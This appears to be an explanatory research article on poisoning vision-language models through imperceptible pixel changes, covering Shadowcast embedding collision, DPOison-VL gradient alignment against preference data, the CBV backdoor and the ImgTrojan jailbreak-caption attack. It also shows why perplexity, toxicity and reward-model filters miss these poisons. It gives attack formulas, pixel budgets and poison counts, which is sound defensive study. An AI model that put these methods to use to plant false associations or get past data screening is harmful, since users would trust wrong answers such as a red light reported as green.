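# Why text-side data filters cannot detect poisons that live in image pixels

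## What a vision-language training set contains and how it is filtered

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about a chart, or find out what a dashboard warning light means. Developers train VLMs on large collections of images paired with text, much of which comes from strangers. Data poisoning means planting examples in such a collection so that a model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose.

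Developers screen their data, and much of the screening checks the text for length, fluency, abuse and advertising language. An attacker can evade these checks by keeping the text true and hiding the harmful part in the image, as changes to pixel values too small for a person to notice.

### The parts of a model

*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers. A connector, often a very small network, converts those numbers into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image with the user's question and writes the answer.

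The list of numbers the encoder produces is the image's embedding. An embedding is a point in a space with many dimensions, where images with similar content lie close together. Photographs of two different golden retrievers may have almost no matching pixels and still have nearby embeddings. Researchers usually measure closeness by straight-line distance or by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The language model receives only what the encoder and connector pass on, not the pixels, so it can barely tell apart two images with nearly the same embedding, however different they look to a person.

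MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, has one of the simplest designs. In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined an existing vision encoder with an existing language model, Vicuna. They froze both, meaning that training left their internal numbers unchanged, and trained only the connector, a single linear layer. The first stage used about 5 million image-text pairs and took ten hours on four graphics processors. The second stage was visual instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on images paired with instructions and good answers. It took 400 steps of 12 examples each, or about seven minutes on one processor.

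Developers freeze the encoder partly to reduce cost and partly because training on a small dataset can make a component that already works worse. When Zhu and colleagues also tuned the Q-Former, a part of the vision module that condenses the encoder's output, the model's scores fell on two question-answering benchmarks, from 58.2 to 52.1 on A-OKVQA and from 32.2 to 28.0 on GQA. Other developers train more of the system than MiniGPT-4's single layer. According to *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study of poisons hidden in images, developers typically freeze the encoder and tune the connector or the language model.

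Ye and colleagues count freezing the encoder as a weakness, because it leaves the encoder without any training against hostile inputs. Freezing also helps attackers plan a poison. Many encoders are public, and a frozen one computes the same embedding after tuning as before, so an attacker with a copy can compute in advance the embedding that the victim's encoder will produce for a given image.

### A training example and where it comes from

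One record in Hugging Face's *LLaVA CC3M Pretrain 595K*, a public training set of web images, consists of a photograph, the instruction "Provide a brief description of the given image" and the answer "olive oil is a healthy ingredient used liberally". A placeholder in the instruction marks where the image belongs. Tuning adjusts the model to make that answer more probable when it is given the image and the instruction. Someone who reads only the text can tell that the answer is grammatical, harmless and a little odd as a description, but not whether the picture shows any olive oil.

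Developers assemble such records from web crawls, public datasets and third parties, according to *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a poison filter of the same name. Many of these sets use photographs from Conceptual Captions, which Google built without human annotators. According to Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, the pipeline started from billions of web pages and took each image together with its alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to a picture. After several rounds of automatic filtering, the training portion held 3,318,333 pairs. Each pair contains a caption and the picture's web address rather than the picture itself, so whoever controls the address can swap the picture after the caption has passed every check.

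The dataset cc-sbu-align is far smaller and was much more carefully made. Zhu and colleagues produced it for MiniGPT-4's second stage, and Xu and colleagues later used it as the clean data into which they mixed their poisons. Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 images at random from Conceptual Captions and had their half-trained model describe each one in detail, prompting it to continue whenever a description had fewer than about 80 tokens (words or pieces of words). The descriptions contained repetitions and broken sentences, so they had ChatGPT repair the text. They then filtered out stock phrases, such as apologies for a mistake, and checked and edited the descriptions by hand. About 3,500 of the 5,000 pairs remained; Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MM-LIMA*, give the exact size as 3,439.

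This small dataset has a large effect. In a test of 100 images, MiniGPT-4 failed on 35% of detailed captions before tuning on it and 2% afterwards. Because seven minutes of tuning can change the model this much, the dataset is also an attractive target for poisoning. Fifty added examples would make up about 1.4% of it.

### Poisons with false text and poisons with true text

Some poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse overall. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, give label flipping as the standard case, in which the attacker assigns wrong labels to training examples. In the attacks that matter here, the attacker wants the model to get one chosen thing wrong and otherwise work normally, since a visibly broken model invites an investigation.

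Suppose an attacker wants the model to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. A crude attack would add photographs of Trump with text about Biden. This is a dirty-label poison, and anyone who looks at both the image and the text will see that they do not match. In a clean-label poison, the text correctly describes what a person sees in the image. The attacker would pair a photograph of Biden with an accurate description of him, but change the pixels imperceptibly so that the example still teaches the wrong association. Xu and colleagues argue that clean-label attacks are more practical against visual instruction tuning, because tuning sets are curated more carefully than the raw web data used in earlier training, and mismatched pairs stand out in them.

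A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker might add a small yellow square to the corner of some training photographs and pair each with an answer that recommends a certain brand. The trained model then describes ordinary photographs normally but recommends the brand when shown a picture with the square. The trigger can also be a word, a sentence or a style of writing in the text. The Trump-to-Biden poison needs no trigger, so it affects anyone who asks about an ordinary photograph of Trump.

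Attacks with a trigger (backdoors) and attacks without one can each have true or false text. For a filter that reads text, only whether the text is true matters.

### What a filter reads

For poisons in image pixels, it is more useful to sort defences by what information goes into the score than by when they act. Surveys often use the second method, grouping defences by whether they act before, during or after training.

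A text-side filter is any screening rule whose score depends only on an example's text. In Google's pipeline, one stage removed captions made up of hashtags or search keywords, along with those that had strongly emotional or adult wording, and let through only 3% of incoming candidates. Wei and colleagues scored the answers in cc-sbu-align in three text-side ways: by length, with a reward model (a model trained on human judgements to predict which of several answers a person would prefer), and by asking GPT-4 to rate each answer from 0 to 100. Although GPT-4 can process images, its rating was text-side because the prompt contained only the instruction and the answer, and stated that they came "without image".

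Pair-consistency checks test whether the image and text in each example match. Google used image classifiers to label each picture and discarded the pair if no word in the caption corresponded to a label, which removed around 60% of the candidates at that stage. Wei and colleagues used the CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings.

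A filter can also examine the image alone. Google's first filter checked images for size, aspect ratio and adult content, and removed more than 65% of candidates. A defender who suspects tampering could instead check the pixels for signs of it.

None of these scores depends on the other examples in the dataset, whereas a dataset-level feature is a measurement of an example that does. Google used such a feature in its last step, keeping only captions about concepts mentioned more than 100 times in the collection, which removed "baguette" but not "dog". Wei and colleagues sorted the images of cc-sbu-align into ten clusters by their embeddings and drew from each to keep the selection varied. TraceGuard compares each example with its nearest neighbours to find groups of examples that push the model in the same direction.

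Training a model on the data takes the most compute of any way to get information about it. Wei and colleagues split cc-sbu-align into 30 subsets of 114 examples, fine-tuned a model on each, and treated the model's average score on four question-answering benchmarks as the subset's true quality. The averages ranged only from 29.51 to 31.69, which suggests how weak the signal from a hundred examples can be. Poisoning defences that use a trained model examine its internals, for instance to find groups of examples that produce unusual activity.

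Most of the filters above are designed to find low-quality data rather than malicious data. Wei and colleagues wanted the 200 most useful examples, and Google wanted clean captions. A well-made poisoned example may rate as excellent by either standard.

### Three measures of success

Poison recall is the share of poisoned examples that a filter removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes. Recall alone doesn't show whether a filter can tell poisoned examples from clean ones, although papers and product pages often lead with it. A filter that deletes 20% of a dataset at random will remove, on average, 20% of the poisons, and one that deletes the whole dataset will have perfect recall.

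The table is based on 3,500 clean examples, about the size of cc-sbu-align, plus 50 poisons. The last row uses the rates that Li and colleagues measured for VDC against *Shadowcast* poisons in the TraceGuard experiments. VDC uses a pretrained vision-language model to check whether the image and text in each pair are consistent.

| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Poison recall | False-positive rate | Poison share of what remains |
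|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.41% |
| Random deletion of 20% | 10 | 700 | 20% | 20% | 1.41% |
| A selective filter (invented) | 10 | 35 | 20% | 1% | 1.14% |
| VDC's measured rates | 7 | 819 | 14% | 23.4% | 1.58% |

The random filter and the selective one have the same recall, but only the selective one removes poisoned examples at a higher rate than clean ones. VDC did worse than chance against these poisons because it removed clean examples at a higher rate than poisoned ones, leaving a slightly larger proportion of poisoned examples in the dataset. In general, filtering multiplies the ratio of poisoned to clean examples by (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate), so the ratio stays the same when recall equals the false-positive rate.

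A quality filter that discards most of a dataset can appear to detect poisons even if it can't. Wei and colleagues kept 200 of the 3,439 examples in cc-sbu-align, which removed about 94% of the data. Keeping 200 examples at random would also remove most of any poisons in the dataset, and a careless evaluator could report this as 94% recall.

A fair test therefore compares a filter with random deletion of the same number of examples. Li and colleagues ran this control in the TraceGuard study. After random deletion, BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on CLIP-style models, still worked more than 87% of the time.

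That last figure is an attack success rate, the share of test images on which the trained model gives the attacker's answer. Xu and colleagues measured it for the Trump-to-Biden attack by showing the model 200 photographs of Trump that they had not used to make the poisons and asking who the person was. An answer counted as a success if it named Biden and did not name Trump. This measure matters most, and a filter's recall does not determine it. In one TraceGuard experiment, on the ToxicTextCLIP attack, the filter removed 91% of the poisons, but the rest were enough to keep the attack working, and its success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%.

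An attack's success rate also needs to be compared with the rate for a clean model. One attack in *Shadowcast* was designed to make a model describe children playing video games as good for their physical health. A model tuned only on clean data did so for about half of the test images, so a 50% success rate on that task would not be evidence of poisoning.

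## How a truthful image–text pair can teach a false answer

A clean-label poison has to teach a model something that a person doesn't find in either the picture or the text. Xu and colleagues showed that an attack they named Shadowcast can do this to vision-language models. It relies on embedding collision, a technique first used against image classifiers. The attacker alters one image until the vision encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a very different image. A person checking the data still sees the first image, but the language model receives an embedding close to that of the second.

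### One poison from start to finish

In the Trump-to-Biden attack, the attacker starts with a collection of photographs of each man. Trump is the original concept, which the model will misidentify, and Biden is the destination concept, which it will name instead. The attacker picks one photograph from each collection, say Biden speaking at a podium and Trump at a rally. The Biden photograph goes into the training data, while the Trump photograph is used only to compute a target embedding.

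The text paired with the Biden photograph must be true and must name Biden. An automatic caption might mention only a man in a suit at a podium, which would teach the model nothing about Biden. Xu and colleagues therefore had one model caption each photograph and another rewrite the caption to stress the destination concept. One of the resulting texts begins "The current U.S. President Joe Biden, clad in a suit and tie" and goes on to mention the speech and the podium. Another describes an unusual picture of Biden in a military uniform with a sword and compares him to Napoleon.

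Next come the pixels. Call the Biden photograph b, the Trump photograph t, the altered photograph p and the vision encoder F. The attacker looks for the p that solves this problem:

minimise ‖F(p) − F(t)‖, subject to |pᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The formula minimises the straight-line distance between the embeddings of the altered photograph and the Trump photograph. The condition after the comma keeps the altered photograph looking like Biden by limiting how much any pixel value may change. This limit, ε, is called the perturbation budget. Xu and colleagues set it at 8 steps out of 255, so a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. To find p, a program repeatedly works out whether raising or lowering each value would bring the embeddings closer, changes all the values slightly, and brings any that exceed the budget back within it.

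The training example pairs p with the Biden text, so a reviewer who opens it sees Biden and reads about Biden. During tuning, the encoder turns p into an embedding close to the Trump photograph's, and training adjusts the language model to make the words "Joe Biden" more probable when it receives that embedding. When someone later uploads an unaltered photograph of Trump and asks who it is, the photograph's embedding is close to p's, and the model answers that this is Joe Biden. In the examples Xu and colleagues print, the poisoned model calls Trump "the current U.S. president Joe Biden", which is the phrasing of the poison texts.

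Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the training answer a low probability. With a frozen encoder, the picture can affect the loss only through its embedding. If the collision were perfect, so that F(p) = F(t), training on the altered Biden photograph with the text "Biden" would have exactly the same effect as training on the Trump photograph with the text "Biden", which is a dirty-label poison. Real collisions are imperfect, and the effect weakens as the distance between the two embeddings grows. If moving the embedding by one unit can change the loss by at most K, the two losses differ by at most K × ‖F(p) − F(t)‖.

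### Why changes too small to see are enough

Changing each pixel value by only 8 steps out of 255 can move a picture of one man to the embedding of another because the attacker can change so many values at once. A colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, and the attacker can change all of them.

Suppose one coordinate of the embedding responds equally strongly to every pixel value, rising with some and falling with others. An attacker who knows which values do which can move each one by 8 steps in whichever direction pushes the coordinate toward its target, and all 270,000 contributions add up. If someone instead moves each value up or down by 8 steps at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is proportional to the square root of 270,000, which is about 520. The attacker's change therefore moves the coordinate roughly 520 times as far as the random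 one, although the two would look equally faint. Real encoders are more complex and less uniform, but the same reasoning holds approximately for small changes.

The attacker needs a copy of the encoder to plan the change, but does not need access to the language model or control over training. Xu and colleagues call this the grey-box setting.

### How many poisons Shadowcast needs

Xu and colleagues tested the attack mainly on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. They froze the encoder and tuned the language model on cc-sbu-align, mixing in between 5 and 200 poisons. Besides the Trump-to-Biden attack, they tried to make the model mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light. A driver who trusted the poisoned model might refuel and keep driving with a faulty engine.

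With 30 poisons, less than 1% of the data, the success rate passed 60%. With more than 50, it exceeded 95% for Trump-to-Biden and 80% for the warning light. The attack also worked when the researchers used three wordings of the question that were not in the tuning data. It still worked after much of the cropping and compression they tried, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

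A second group has since rerun the attack to produce poisoned models for testing a detector. In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 with Shadowcast poisons for four pairs of concepts at each of eight poison rates. The counts in the table give these rates when combined with 3,500 clean examples.

| Poisons per 3,500 clean examples | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
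| 5 | 0.14% | 16.2% |
| 10 | 0.28% | 21.9% |
| 20 | 0.57% | 48.8% |
| 30 | 0.86% | 73.4% |
| 50 | 1.42% | 81.4% |
| 100 | 2.85% | 88.3% |
| 150 | 4.28% | 95.2% |
| 200 | 5.71% | 94.5% |

Most of the rise happens between 10 and 30 poisons, and after 50 each further poison adds little. The 16.2% in the top row may owe little to poisoning. If the four pairs are those of the original study, they include the video-game task, on which a clean model already gives the attacker's answer about half the time. The average over four tasks would then start at around 12% with no poison, barely below 16.2%. That baseline doesn't explain the steep part of the curve, which fits what Xu and colleagues reported, even though Ge and colleagues trained for two passes over the data instead of one.

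On this curve, a filter that catches 50 of 100 poisons lowers the success rate only from about 88% to 81%.

### Poisons that teach an argument

A VLM answers in sentences, so an attacker can try to make it state a false claim as well as a wrong name. In what Xu and colleagues call a persuasion attack, the destination concept is a claim. They tried to make the model describe hamburgers and fries as healthy food, and video games as good for children's physical health. The poisons are constructed the same way as before. The images show real salads and fruit, or real children playing football, and all the texts are accurate descriptions of the benefits of the vitamins or the exercise.

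Counting successes is harder here because a model can call a meal healthy in many ways. Xu and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to check whether each answer made the attacker's claim. Human raters agreed with it on 99% of 270 responses per task.

The poisoned models' answers show two kinds of error. In the first, the model describes something that is not in the picture. Shown a hamburger and fries, one model said that the food was healthy because it consisted of fresh vegetables, including tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, and another answer mentioned broccoli. This error is expected from embedding collision, because an embedding that used to lead to words about hamburgers now leads to words about salad. In the second kind of error, the model recognises the scene but still draws the attacker's conclusion. In one of the video-game examples, the poisoned model correctly said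 that the girl was playing a video game, then argued that this improves reflexes and can be a form of exercise.

The raters also scored the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence and relevance to the picture. Coherence stayed about the same after poisoning, but relevance fell slightly on the junk-food task, as expected when answers mention vegetables that weren't in the picture.

### Attackers who lack the victim's encoder

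A developer who keeps the encoder secret may still be vulnerable. Xu and colleagues tested this by making poisons with two other open VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and using them to poison LLaVA-1.5. The three models differ in their encoders, connectors and language models. The attack became weaker overall but generally still worked. Adding more poisons made it more successful on every task, except on junk food when the poisons came from MiniGPT-v2.

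A drop is expected because the attacker minimises a distance in one encoder's space and the victim model uses a different encoder. Some of the effect probably survives because encoders trained on similar pictures come to rely on similar features, so a change that pushes an image towards Trump in one encoder pushes it part of the way in another. Researchers have long seen the same effect when trying to fool image classifiers. Like LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 was vulnerable to poisoning. Poisons made with it and used against it succeeded more than half the time with about 50 examples.

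### Poisoning the data that teaches preferences

Visual instruction tuning gives the model one good answer per example. Developers often add a later stage that trains on preference pairs, each made up of an image, a question, a better answer (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). They use it to make models safer and to stop them describing objects that aren't in the image. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked this stage by altering only the images.

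Many developers train on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage began. Write π for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ for the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. DPO computes

m = log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

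and adjusts the model so that m goes up. At the start the two models are identical and m is 0. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, m becomes log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. The loss falls as m rises, with smaller and smaller gains once the model already strongly favours the chosen answer.

A poisoned pair in this attack might contain a photograph of Biden with altered pixels, a question asking who the person is, a chosen answer naming Biden and a rejected answer naming Trump. An annotator would choose and reject the same answers. The wording doesn't reveal the poisoning either, because Jian and Yang took both answers from the victim model. Before any poisoning, they asked it about real photographs of Biden and of Trump, and kept only answers that clearly named one man.

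The attacker wants such a pair to teach the model to say "Biden" when it sees Trump, even though the pair appears to teach it to say "Biden" when it sees Biden.

### Gradient alignment

Embedding collision could make a truthful image–text pair teach a false answer. Jian and Yang chose gradient alignment instead, which directly targets the altered image's effect on training, regardless of what the image resembles.

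A gradient lists, for each model parameter, the rate at which some quantity changes as that parameter increases. Training computes the gradient of the loss and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, so each example's gradient determines what the model learns from it.

The attacker cares instead about what Jian and Yang call the preference margin. They compute it on clean photographs of Trump by subtracting the model's score for the false answer from its score for the correct one. Each score is a log-probability divided by the answer's length, so that long answers are not penalised. The margin is positive if the correct answer scores higher on average, and negative if the attack has reversed that order.

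Ideally, the attacker would choose the pixel changes that make the margin as low as possible at the end of training. But checking even one choice this way would take a whole training run. Jian and Yang instead look ahead by a single training step from the public starting model. For a step of size η,

new margin ≈ old margin − η × (G · C + G · P)

where G is the gradient of the margin, C the gradient from the clean data and P the gradient from the poisons. The dots stand for inner products: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The attacker can't touch C, which leaves P. So the attacker alters the pixels, within the same budget of 8 steps out of 255, until P points as nearly as possible in the direction of G.

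A toy model with two parameters shows the effect. Let G be (3, 4) and let the step size be 0.1. An unaltered Biden photograph might produce the gradient (0.8, −0.6). Its inner product with G is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so training on it doesn't change the model's margin on Trump photographs. Suppose the pixel changes turn that gradient into (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length. The inner product is now 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and the margin falls by 0.5 in one step, even though the text is unchanged.

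As Li and colleagues explain in their analysis of poisons, an example's gradient in any linear layer is the product of the signal entering the layer and the error at its output. The answers strongly influence the error, but the image affects the signal, so pixels can change the gradient's direction.

Jian and Yang made more poisons than they needed (1,195 candidates for Trump-to-Biden), ranked them by how far each should lower the margin, and kept the best. They also derived how many poisons are enough. Suppose the average score on this ranking must exceed a threshold k for the preference to reverse, and the clean examples average c while the poisons average s. The ratio of poisons to clean examples must then exceed (k − c) / (s − k). With invented values of k = 1, c = 0 and s = 51, that ratio is 2%. The derivation assumes smooth functions and plain gradient descent, but the experiments used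 a more elaborate optimiser, so the formula isn't guaranteed to hold for them. It does explain how a few poisons that all shift the preference the same way can outweigh thousands of clean examples that have no consistent effect on it.

The method requires more access to the model than Shadowcast does. Its gradients run through the language model as well as the encoder, so the attacker needs the complete starting model. A growing number of developers fine-tune models with public weights, which an attacker can download.

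### Correct annotations cost the attacker little

Jian and Yang tried to teach three false answers: that Trump is Biden, that a red car is blue, and that a red traffic light is green. Their clean data held 12,283 preference pairs, many built on cc-sbu-align, so a 2% poison rate meant adding about 246 pairs and a 5% rate meant adding about 614. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model from Alibaba, averaged over three runs.

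| What the attacker adds | Trump as Biden (2% poison) | Red car as blue (5%) | Red light as green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Correct pairs with random noise in the images | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Correct pairs with embedding collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Correct pairs with gradient alignment, picked at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Correct pairs with gradient alignment, best picked (DPOison-VL) | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
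| Openly swapped preferences, images unaltered | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

In the last row, the attacker uses false annotations, adding real photographs of Trump with the Biden answer marked as the better one. Any annotator who looked would catch this. Compared with correct annotations, the false ones gained only 4 points on the Trump task and half a point on the traffic light, and they did slightly worse on the car, so the attacker loses almost nothing by keeping every annotation correct.

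The pairs in the random-noise row had noise within the same pixel limit but taught the model nothing false, so the mere presence of extra pairs that favour "Biden" or "green" can't explain the attack. Picking the best candidates adds 5 to 7 points, as the two gradient-alignment rows show, but most of the attack's effect comes from designing the pixel changes.

The poisoned model still performed well on the subjects shown in the poison images. It named Biden correctly in 86.0% of his photographs, compared with 88.5% for a model trained without poisons, and it did better than the clean model on blue cars and green lights. A developer who tested it only on those subjects would find nothing wrong. But when shown a red traffic light, it answered that the light was green and that traffic could proceed.

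A language model judged all these answers, and Jian and Yang's own counts came within 2.5 points of the judge's. A larger model was not reliably safer, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was harder to poison than the smaller version on the traffic light but easier on the car. The method also worked for persuasion. With 2% poison, the smaller Qwen3-VL produced the junk-food claim 97.0% of the time and the larger one 87.0%. InternVL3.5-8B, from another family of open models, produced it 48.5% of the time with 2% poison and 73.5% with 5%.

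### Transfer, and the cleanest test of the pixels

Jian and Yang also tested the images they had made for Qwen3-VL-2B on three other models. They trained each model twice on the same questions, answers and annotations, once with the altered images and once with the originals.

| Victim model | Images | Trump as Biden | Red car as blue | Red light as green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
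| Qwen3-VL-8B | Altered | 16.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Original | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Altered | 12.5% | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | Original | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | Altered | 20.5% | 15.5% | 59.0% |

As with Shadowcast, the attack was much less effective when transferred to another model. Some of the low figures for Trump may reflect the InternVL models' frequent refusals to identify people rather than resistance to the attack.

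In this experiment, the text in each pair of rows is identical, so any filter that scores text alone would have given each harmful example the same score as its harmless counterpart. The difference between 0.5% and 59.0% comes entirely from pixels.

### Why embedding collision did poorly on preference data

Shadowcast's technique passed 95% on LLaVA-1.5 with about 50 examples. On Qwen3-VL-2B, about 246 preference pairs built the same way reached 12.5%, and the two colour tasks stayed near 2%. Jian and Yang suggest that collision suits classification better than preference training, where answers have finer-grained meanings than class labels.

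If the collision had been perfect and the encoder had not changed during training, a Biden photograph with Trump's embedding, with "Biden" chosen and "Trump" rejected, would have acted exactly like a Trump photograph with the preferences openly swapped. In the table of results, the open swap succeeded 83.8% of the time, but the collision attack succeeded only 12.5% of the time. The altered images must therefore have stopped well short of their target embeddings, and the model still distinguished them from real photographs of Trump.

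A likely reason is that collision uses part of its pixel budget on features that don't affect the answer. It aims to match the whole embedding of one particular photograph, including the background, lighting and pose. A picture of a blue car on a beach must resemble a picture of a red car outside a garage in every respect that the encoder registers, although the attacker needs only the part that bears on colour. Gradient alignment uses the whole budget to change the answer. This explanation is still an inference, because the two studies used different models, data and stages of training, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

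### A backdoor without a pixel limit

Shadowcast and DPOison-VL work without a trigger. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a clean-label backdoor, triggered by a single faint noise pattern that the attacker can lay over any picture. In the main test, the trained model described people correctly in normal images and called them dogs in images with the pattern.

Guo and colleagues make their poisons with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, they steer the image so that its embedding moves towards the embeddings of an image containing the trigger and of that image's description. They compute these embeddings with CLIP, so they need no access to the victim model. The generator redraws only the part of the original photograph that a heat map marks as most important for recognising its subject. The rest of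 the photograph and the caption stay unchanged.

Pixels in the redrawn part can change by any amount. Jian and Yang's altered images differ from the originals by an average of about 5 steps out of 255. Guo and colleagues' reported distortion figures work out to 16 to 18 steps, averaged over the whole picture. On a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, Jian and Yang's images score 0.87 to 0.90 and Guo and colleagues' score about 0.71. The comparison is rough because the image sets differ, but the gap is wide.

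Guo and colleagues accept this distance deliberately. They want a picture that looks natural, whether or not it matches the original, and they argue that images altered within a pixel limit show visible specks in plain backgrounds. Their objection to the limit is reasonable because it measures distance from an original that a data reviewer normally never sees. Their side-by-side pictures are weaker evidence. They gave the competing methods a "perturbation rate" of 0.1, and if that is the pixel limit on a scale from 0 to 1, it is more than three times what Xu and colleagues allowed.

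They also dispute that Shadowcast is a clean-label attack, because it pairs its images with newly written texts. By their definition, the attacker must take an existing pair and leave its text unchanged. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Shadowcast's texts do describe its images, but it matters to anyone who screens text. A filter can examine new captions, which keep returning to one subject, but if the attacker alters only the images, the dataset's text stays exactly as it was.

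Guo and colleagues report attack success rates of 83% to 88% on four VLMs, for both captioning and question answering, when 5% of the data was poisoned. With 2% poisoned, the rate was about 60%. In the 5% tests, backdoors with false text succeeded 88% to 95% of the time, while older clean-label methods designed for classifiers succeeded at most 15% of the time.

These figures need confirmation. In the only independent rerun of CBV, which Li and colleagues did for their TraceGuard experiments, their measure of the attack's success was only 4.4% before any filtering. They took their attack settings from the original papers or the official code, and nothing in either study explains so large a difference. Shadowcast, by contrast, has worked for a second group.

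## What text filters measure and why the pixels cannot change their score

Developers use text-side filters to catch nonsense strings, abusive answers and hidden instructions, and some work against poisons that contain such text. But the text in a poison like Shadowcast contains only true sentences.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The filter feeds the text to a model and records the probability p that the model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

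perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Fluent prose scores low, while random characters, scrambled sentences and out-of-place words score high. The filter removes every example that scores above a chosen cut-off.

High perplexity can expose an old kind of backdoor trigger, a rare token such as "cf" inserted into a normal sentence. Suppose a sentence of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 10, and the attacker inserts a token with a probability of one in a million. The perplexity rises to about 17. In a caption of 200 tokens with the same starting perplexity, the insertion raises it only to about 10.6, which no sensible cut-off would catch. ONION, a defence for text models, therefore tests each word separately. It uses the language model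 GPT-2 to recompute the perplexity without that word, and deletes the word if the perplexity falls enough.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tried ONION on four kinds of trigger. They planted each one in 20% of a set of 52,000 text instructions, so that the trained model would turn abusive whenever the trigger appeared. They applied ONION to the user's question rather than to the training data, so the results show what perplexity can pick up, not how well it would clean a dataset. These are the attack success rates for Llama2-7B, an open language model:

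| Trigger | No defence | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token "cf" | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| Question reworded in GPT-4o's style | 83.5% | 53.7% |
| A fixed, fluent sentence about watching a film | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| A fixed grammatical pattern | 96.3% | 86.6% |

ONION did best against the rare token and much worse against the fluent sentence, in which no single word stands out. The good result did not hold when Kim and Lee planted refusals instead of abuse in another model, Qwen3-8B. There, ONION raised the success rate of the rare-token attack from 42.2% to 60.6%. A model may also refuse a question because words are missing, and that refusal would count as a success for the attacker.

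Perplexity is even less useful for detecting poisons that have no trigger. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 to measure the perplexity of biased answers written for an instruction-tuning set. The biased answers averaged 7.8 and the harmless ones 14.1. Averages don't determine how many poisons a given cut-off would catch, but a filter that removes high scores relies on poisons scoring higher than harmless text, and here they scored lower on average. A defender could remove text with suspiciously low perplexity instead, but that would also remove honest text written by a good language model.

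Most of the clean text in cc-sbu-align is of that sort because language models drafted and corrected it. LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-3.5-turbo produced the Shadowcast captions in much the same way, so the two sets of text probably have similar perplexities, although Xu and colleagues report no perplexity measurements.

Attackers who put the payload in the text have to give something up to stay hidden. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to insert a chosen word, such as a year or a country, into poems and stories. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned answers, a second model rated how naturally the word fitted in, and the researchers kept the best of up to three attempts. With ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 models in each model's most vulnerable setting.

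Sun and colleagues call these poisons indistinguishable from harmless examples, but they ran no filter to check, and the claim is hard to believe for some of the stronger settings. Mentioning the word five times in each poison roughly doubled the success rate compared with mentioning it once. When the attacker wanted one fixed word, average success at the same length fell from 57.7% to 26.0% with a single mention. The training examples for a fixed word also printed it in capitals, and a reader would notice a poem containing GUATEMALA five times. In a pixel poison, the false lesson is in the image, so the attacker can make the text as bland as they like, as long as it still names the destination concept.

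### Toxicity classifiers and reward models

A toxicity classifier, trained on texts that people have labelled, takes a text and estimates how likely it is to be abusive, threatening or obscene. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a preference score, where higher is better. Developers can use either to screen a dataset by removing the examples with the worst scores. This should work well against a poison that uses openly insulting answers to teach a model to insult its users.

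Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *ImgTrojan*, tested this kind of screening on a poison for vision-language models. Their attack puts the payload in the captions and leaves the images unchanged, the reverse of Shadowcast. It replaces the description of an ordinary photograph with a jailbreak prompt, which is text designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. One of their two prompts, AntiGPT, instructs the model to act as the opposite of its normal self.

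During training, the model learns to recite the jailbreak prompt when asked to describe that photograph. The attacker later uploads the same photograph, asks for a description, and then makes a harmful request. The model's description has already put the jailbreak prompt in the conversation, although the attacker never typed it.

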